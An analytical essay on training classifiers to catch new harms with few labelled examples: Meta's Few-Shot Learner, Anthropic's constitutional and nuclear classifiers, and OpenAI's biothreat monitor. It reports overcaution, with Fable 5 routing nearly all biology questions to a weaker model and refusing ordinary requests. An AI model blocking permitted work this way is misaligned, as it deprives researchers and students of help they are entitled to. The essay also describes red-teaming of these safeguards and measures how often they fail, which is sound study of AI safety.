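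Facebook also made changes that didn't depend on recognizing violence. Viewers could report a live video for violence or terrorism with one click, and anyone who posted especially serious violations lost access to livestreaming for 30 days. Measures like these work as soon as a new harm appears, although one-click reporting would have helped in Christchurch only if one of the 200 viewers had used it.

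### Few-Shot Learner

According to Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021), the company typically needed several months to collect and label the thousands or even millions of examples required to train a classifier for a new kind of content. Meta said that Few-Shot Learner, a system it announced in December 2021, could start acting on new content within weeks.

The system trains first on billions of general examples of language, then on violating and borderline content that Meta has labeled over the years, and finally on a short text explaining the new policy. A developer can give it the policy alone, the policy with fewer than 50 examples, or a somewhat larger set of examples for further training.

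To classify a post, the system turns the label into a sentence and checks whether that sentence follows from the post. In Meta's example, somebody professes love for an ethnic group, adds that this is a joke and wishes the whole group dead. The system then checks whether "This is hate speech" follows. Because the label is an ordinary sentence, adding a category can start with writing a new sentence, and the model can use what it has already learned about the words.

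Few-Shot Learner needs fewer labeled examples of a new harm, but it depends heavily on labeled examples of older ones. Similarly, in the academic experiments, five examples of a new rule helped most when combined with related examples from older rules. A company without Meta's labeled history might see much smaller gains.

Meta published little about Few-Shot Learner's accuracy. On average, it did 12% better than other few-shot methods, which also learn from few labels, and up to 55% better. Those figures don't show how far it fell short of a classifier trained on plenty of labels, or what share of a new harm it caught.

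Meta tested the system on two tasks. One was to find posts that discourage COVID-19 vaccination with misleading claims, such as "Vaccine or DNA changer?" The other was to improve an existing classifier for content that comes close to inciting violence, such as a post asking whether someone needs all of his teeth. The first was a fairly new harm, and the second was a new variation on an old one. Meta said the system helped reduce the prevalence of such content in live tests but gave no figures for either task.

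Meta published a chart of falling hate speech prevalence, but its *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content* credits the decline to Few-Shot Learner together with older classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to the News Feed. The chart therefore can't show how much Few-Shot Learner contributed, and hate speech was not a new category of harm.

Meta also predicted that the time from writing a policy to enforcing it would shrink by orders of magnitude. A cut from four months to four weeks, for instance, would be a factor of about four, which is less than one order of magnitude. Elsewhere in the announcement, the company said more cautiously that AI had a long way to go before it could read dozens of pages of policy and immediately know how to enforce them.

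Large language models have since brought that closer. In a November 2026 statement, Meta said its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to employees, the systems often miss nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that break no rule. Meta's percentages are averages, so they could be correct even if the systems do badly on particular languages or on recently added rules.

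The new systems may also change where labels come from. By mid-2026 AI was doing half of Meta's content review, and Hutchinson (2026) reports that the company plans to replace 90% of its content review staff with AI. With far fewer reviewers, Meta would collect fewer human labels as a by-product of enforcement. It may need fewer labels for harms its models already detect, but it would have to find people to label examples of a new one.

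## Published results on screening for nuclear and biological misuse

AI developers that screen for nuclear and biological weapons work have even fewer labeled examples than Meta has for a newly banned kind of post. Meta can wait for users to report examples, but an AI developer wants to stop the first serious attempt at a weapon, so it can't wait for enough attempts to learn from. Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards against weapons development when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, calling this a precautionary decision based on the model's improved scores in the company's own evaluations. Classifiers like these started with almost no labeled history, so their results should show how well substitutes for that history work, but labeled examples are also scarce for testing them.

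### Why real examples are scarce

An error at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how rare the harm is. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's biology classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, 378 came from red teaming (in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers), and only 62 had some other origin.

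That is about one transcript for every two million exchanges. The hateful threats in OpenAI's random sample were roughly 600 times as common. At 30 seconds an exchange, finding 100 such transcripts by random reading would take about 900 years of full-time work. The comparison is crude, because contractors aren't typical users and one transcript can contain many exchanges. Some of the 62 may also be harmless, and Sonnet 5 may have missed others. Even if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, random reading would be too slow for building a training set.

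The other 1,135 transcripts present a second problem, because if a developer trained on everything that Sonnet 5 flagged, about 95% of its harmful examples would come from its own staff or from people imitating an attacker. Anthropic couldn't collect labels during those 11 months either, because the setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged conversations.

Secrecy worsens the shortage of labeled examples. Much of what governments know about building nuclear weapons is classified. AI developers have real conversations, but have promised to protect their users' data. In biology, a realistic example of a harmful answer may be dangerous to share. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused its models, withholds the research techniques involved and most details of the biological agents. Other developers can learn from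 it what sort of work to look for, but they can't train a classifier on it.

Even when a developer finds a relevant conversation, it may not know how to label it, because legitimate work can also involve pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ that the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from toxic components of snake venom. Asking users about their purpose wouldn't always help. Anthropic's report describes Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. One of these researchers could have honestly described the work as defensive and still misled the person labeling it.

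### Training data from written rules

Because real examples are hard to get, developers have language models write artificial ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team led by Anthropic researchers, describe this approach in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They start with a "constitution", a list of rules for what the classifier should block and what it should allow. The rules for allowed content need as much care as the rules for blocked content. For example, the classifier should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas.

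A language model then writes many requests and answers of each kind, varying their language and style. The developers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. They also measure how often the classifiers block harmless material by mistake. If the rules change, the developers can generate a new training set without waiting for anyone to break the new rules.

In a test with 10,000 synthetic attacks, the unprotected model gave harmful answers to 86% and the model protected by classifiers to 4.4%. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had held up well against more than 3,000 hours of attempts by outside testers, but it refused far too many harmless requests. An early classifier built without labeled history can therefore have high recall but also a high false positive rate, and its developers may need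 several rounds of work to lower it.

These results are much better than OpenAI's early ones, in which large amounts of noisy synthetic text made a classifier worse. One likely reason is that the language models used to write the examples had improved greatly. Another is that the constitution specified which content was permitted and which was prohibited, and the models wrote examples of each, whereas OpenAI had labeled many passages according to the prompt that produced them. But the 4.4% still isn't a miss rate for real misuse, because the test attacks were also written by a language model.

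A synthetic training set is also limited to situations that the rule writers anticipated or the language model generated. Anthropic encountered this limit with its nuclear classifier.

### The nuclear classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, and Anthropic announced a joint classifier after working together for over a year. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) covered the announcement on August 21, 2025. The classifier tries to distinguish people who want help with a nuclear weapon from those asking about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

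NNSA staff red teamed Claude in a secure environment for a year. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons development, written at a classification level that allowed them to share it. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, generated test prompts based on examples from the NNSA, and sent the classifier's results back. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process. This arrangement protected the NNSA's secrets and didn't require Anthropic to hand over any user's conversation.

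In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it classified 96.2% of the prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the tests used more than 300 prompts.

Anthropic doesn't say how many of the test prompts were harmless, but the proportion can be calculated from the published percentages. There were no false positives, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). For example, the percentages would fit a test with 85 harmless prompts and 231 harmful ones, 12 of which the classifier missed.

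The test of 85 prompts was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. It produced no false positives, but by the rule of three, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. If one in every 1,000 conversations about nuclear subjects were harmful, an invented figure that is probably too high, the classifier could raise about 35 false alarms for each harmful conversation.

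The 94.8% recall figure is based on more prompts. If the classifier missed 12 of 231, its true recall on prompts of this kind is probably between 91% and 97%. The range should be wider if many prompts were variants of the same NNSA example. Both results would also be too favorable if Anthropic measured them on prompts it had already used to refine the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether it did.

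Accuracy, which news stories reported, is the least useful of the three figures because nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, while almost none of Claude's real conversations are.

Anthropic then ran the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic and found that real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. These false alarms came from a shift in harmless conversation, since the harm hadn't changed. Synthetic examples written before the news broke would be unlikely to cover that shift.

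Anthropic's red teamers also sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing the classifier was running, and it flagged them. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one way, because nobody designed those prompts with this classifier in mind. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts there were, and red teamers' prompts may be more blatant than those of someone hiding a real purpose. The company says the classifier works well in real use, but doesn't give a recall or false positive rate.

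### Whether the nuclear classifier is needed

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and doubts that the classifier serves any purpose. Gault (2025) included Khlaaf's criticism in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a Wired article asking whether the company's approach would work. Khlaaf called the company's promise both a magic trick and security theater, according to the AI Now Institute's summary of the article, also titled *Anthropic Has a Plan*. A language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

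One answer is that a model may be able to help without knowing any secrets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes an exercise in which teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams with one. The model seems to have made up for missing expertise by applying published knowledge. The exercise only partly answers Khlaaf's point, because it involved just six teams in a different science, and a nuclear weapon also requires materials that no chatbot can supply.

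A classifier can be useful even when the model's reply would be worthless, because it can alert the developer to someone who is trying to build a weapon. Anthropic also presents the tool as preparation for more capable models.

Khlaaf's objection is about how much harm the classifier prevents, so it could be correct even if the classifier caught every harmful prompt. It also matters for the labels because, if Claude could provide little dangerous information, a year of red teaming would have produced many worrying questions but few dangerous answers. A classifier built on that experience might be better at judging users' questions than a more capable model's answers.

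### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic's biology classifiers are older than its nuclear one, but Fable 5 raised a new category of biological harm. The older classifiers are meant to stop people with basic training from getting help with known weapons. According to the system card, Anthropic thought Fable 5's underlying model could also help well-resourced teams of experts develop new weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its formal threshold for that danger, though less clearly than earlier models had. It therefore added classifiers that restrict advanced biological research in general, most of which is legitimate.

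Anthropic released the model in June 2026 in two forms. Fable 5, the public version, sent nearly all biology questions to a weaker fallback model. Mythos 5, which went to a small number of vetted partners, had no such restrictions. The system card says Anthropic prioritized the classifiers' coverage over their precision to launch sooner. Anthropic also warned in its launch announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal.

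Users soon noticed the refusals. In *Access versus catastrophe*, Constantin (2026) quotes one who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Other users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

The August update, released about two months after launch, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment on the rewritten constitution, and it didn't describe using any examples of real misuse in the new training data. This supports the idea that clearer rules can partly substitute for a labeled history, at least in reducing false alarms.

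The 85% reduction is hard to interpret because it counts both correct and mistaken fallbacks. Suppose the launch version would have triggered fallbacks on 1,000 requests and the new version does so on 150 of them. If the new version still catches everything its rules cover, at most 150 of the original 1,000 belonged in the category, and the launch version's precision was 15% or less. But the new version may be missing some requests it should catch, in which case the launch version was more precise than this and some of the reduction came from lower recall. Anthropic could have cut fallbacks by 85% just by raising the threshold.

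A miss rate would help settle the question, but Anthropic didn't publish one with the update. The system card has a section on attempts by outside testers and others to defeat the cybersecurity safeguards, but no equivalent section for biology.

Some of the remaining blocks wouldn't count as mistakes under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model because it considers them dual use, and it acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. When the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's question about a virus, it is following those rules, though the researcher would probably call the block a false positive.

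### A recall figure from OpenAI

OpenAI published a recall figure for a similar system in its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. The system is a monitor that reads conversations and reasons about whether they could help someone create a biological threat. Red teamers spent about 1,000 hours testing the models and marked 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the monitor blocked all but four of these, or 98.7%.

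People took part in these 309 conversations, which makes them more realistic than prompts written by a model. If the conversations were independent, the true recall on such conversations would be between about 97% and 99.6%. But the same testers may have used similar approaches many times, in which case the conversations provide less evidence than 309 independent ones would. OpenAI pointed out that the simulation also didn't account for people who try again after a block.

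The recall figures of 98.7% for OpenAI's monitor and 94.8% for Anthropic's nuclear classifier don't show which system is better, because the two detect different harms and the companies tested them on different material. Judging either system also requires weighing recall against false positives, as the launch of Fable 5 showed.

### Five cases that are hard to label

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes in unusual detail the biology requests that its classifiers screen. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. It describes most as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable dual-use potential, and it presents five cases in detail.

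| Research | What the classifiers did | Why the label is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to enhance chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Blocked it | Similar work can lead to vaccines, but a military institute would do the research |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Kept it off the more capable models | It could help to spot a natural pandemic early or to cause one |
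| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Let it through | The work aimed to weaken the virus, but the knowledge could also help to strengthen it |
| Collection of venom molecules | Mostly let it through | The goal was new medicines, but some of the molecules can paralyze |
| Redesign of toxins | Mostly let it through | The stated aims were largely medical, but the researcher kept the toxins' identities vague |

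Anthropic says it isn't claiming that any of these researchers intended harm. But Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who read the report before publication, said the findings supported concerns that bad actors were trying to use advanced AI in secret, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If well-informed people can disagree about these cases, ordinary labelers probably would too.

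How many of these five cases the classifiers missed depends on the definition of harm. Anthropic says the classifiers let the venom and toxin work through by design, because they are meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. By that definition, the company can say they worked wherever the rules applied. Someone who considered all five cases dangerous would say they missed three. Neither count is a recall figure, because Anthropic chose the cases for their interest. It also identified several partly from other evidence, such as users hiding their location, so it may not know about similar work by people who left no such evidence.

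A developer could label these conversations by subject, which reviewers can do fairly consistently, but then a lot of useful science would be labeled harmful. Labeling by intent would be fairer, but nobody knows the intent. The developer could also consider who is asking, as Anthropic did with the chikungunya application. The grant text suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the plan to do the work at a military institute was one reason the company investigated further. A classifier that reads only one request often won't have that information.

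A classifier trained on labels based on intent would have a high error floor on its learning curve, and more examples would do little to lower it. The same is true of bullying on Facebook. Anthropic similarly concludes that where nobody can reliably tell what a user intends, a classifier can't allow the good uses and also stop the bad ones. But an explicit request for help with a nuclear weapon is harmful whoever sends it, which may be part of why the NNSA could check the nuclear labels one by one.

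The report also shows how a new harm category can get its first examples. Since November 2025, Anthropic's investigators have found several groups using Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, such as guided rockets and armed drones. The company used the findings to improve its safeguards, and it recently launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. The report describes six of the investigations, far fewer than the thousands of examples classifiers have traditionally needed, although each investigation could involve many conversations.

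One of those investigations shows why counting labeled requests can mislead. A buyer in Russia used Claude to find suppliers of equipment with both civilian and military uses. Each request for a price or a tender document looked ordinary, so a person labeling them one at a time would have marked most of them harmless. Investigators saw the harm only when they looked at the account as a whole.

### What developers do while labels are missing

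Developers must decide how to handle a new harm before they can train a good classifier for it. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose broad blocking, which takes effect immediately and needs few examples because recognizing biology is much easier than recognizing dangerous biology. This mostly burdens researchers, doctors and students. Withholding the model would also have denied it to everyone who wanted it for something else.

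Researchers whose questions keep getting blocked may take them to a competitor. In the chikungunya case, the company that gave the researchers access to Claude began sending sensitive questions to other developers' models. Anthropic then had less chance of seeing what those researchers asked next, and the other developers may not have been looking for such questions.

Expert review can supply the context that a classifier lacks. NNSA experts checked the labels for the nuclear classifier, and Anthropic's investigators pieced together the five biology cases. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological risks. But few people have the necessary knowledge, and fewer still have access to classified information. Reviewers also need to read users' conversations, so the company must store those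 conversations, and some customers pay for services that store nothing.

Review can also be slow. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic thinks this did limited harm because its classifiers had kept the work on weaker models that could offer mostly clerical help. After the company banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator returned within days.

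Access programs let vetted researchers use a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. The company argues that this is the only safe way to provide its models' most advanced biological abilities, since a researcher's identity and employer can be better evidence of the risk than the wording of a question. Users have to prove who they are, which may be difficult for a capable scientist without a recognized employer.

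The developer also has to vet people well, which the contractor episode shows is hard. Anthropic left the vetting of those 50,000 people to outside vendors, many of which couldn't have screened out even someone seeking help with a known weapon. The company has acknowledged that such a person could probably have been hired. A program that checked only whether an applicant was a real scientist at a real institution might also have approved the bird flu researcher, who worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context.

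Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report growing calls for US officials to review new models and set safety standards, in place of voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks. Officials could also test a classifier against classified examples that its developer isn't allowed to see. But they would have the same difficulty judging intent when a working scientist has a plausible medical reason for asking.
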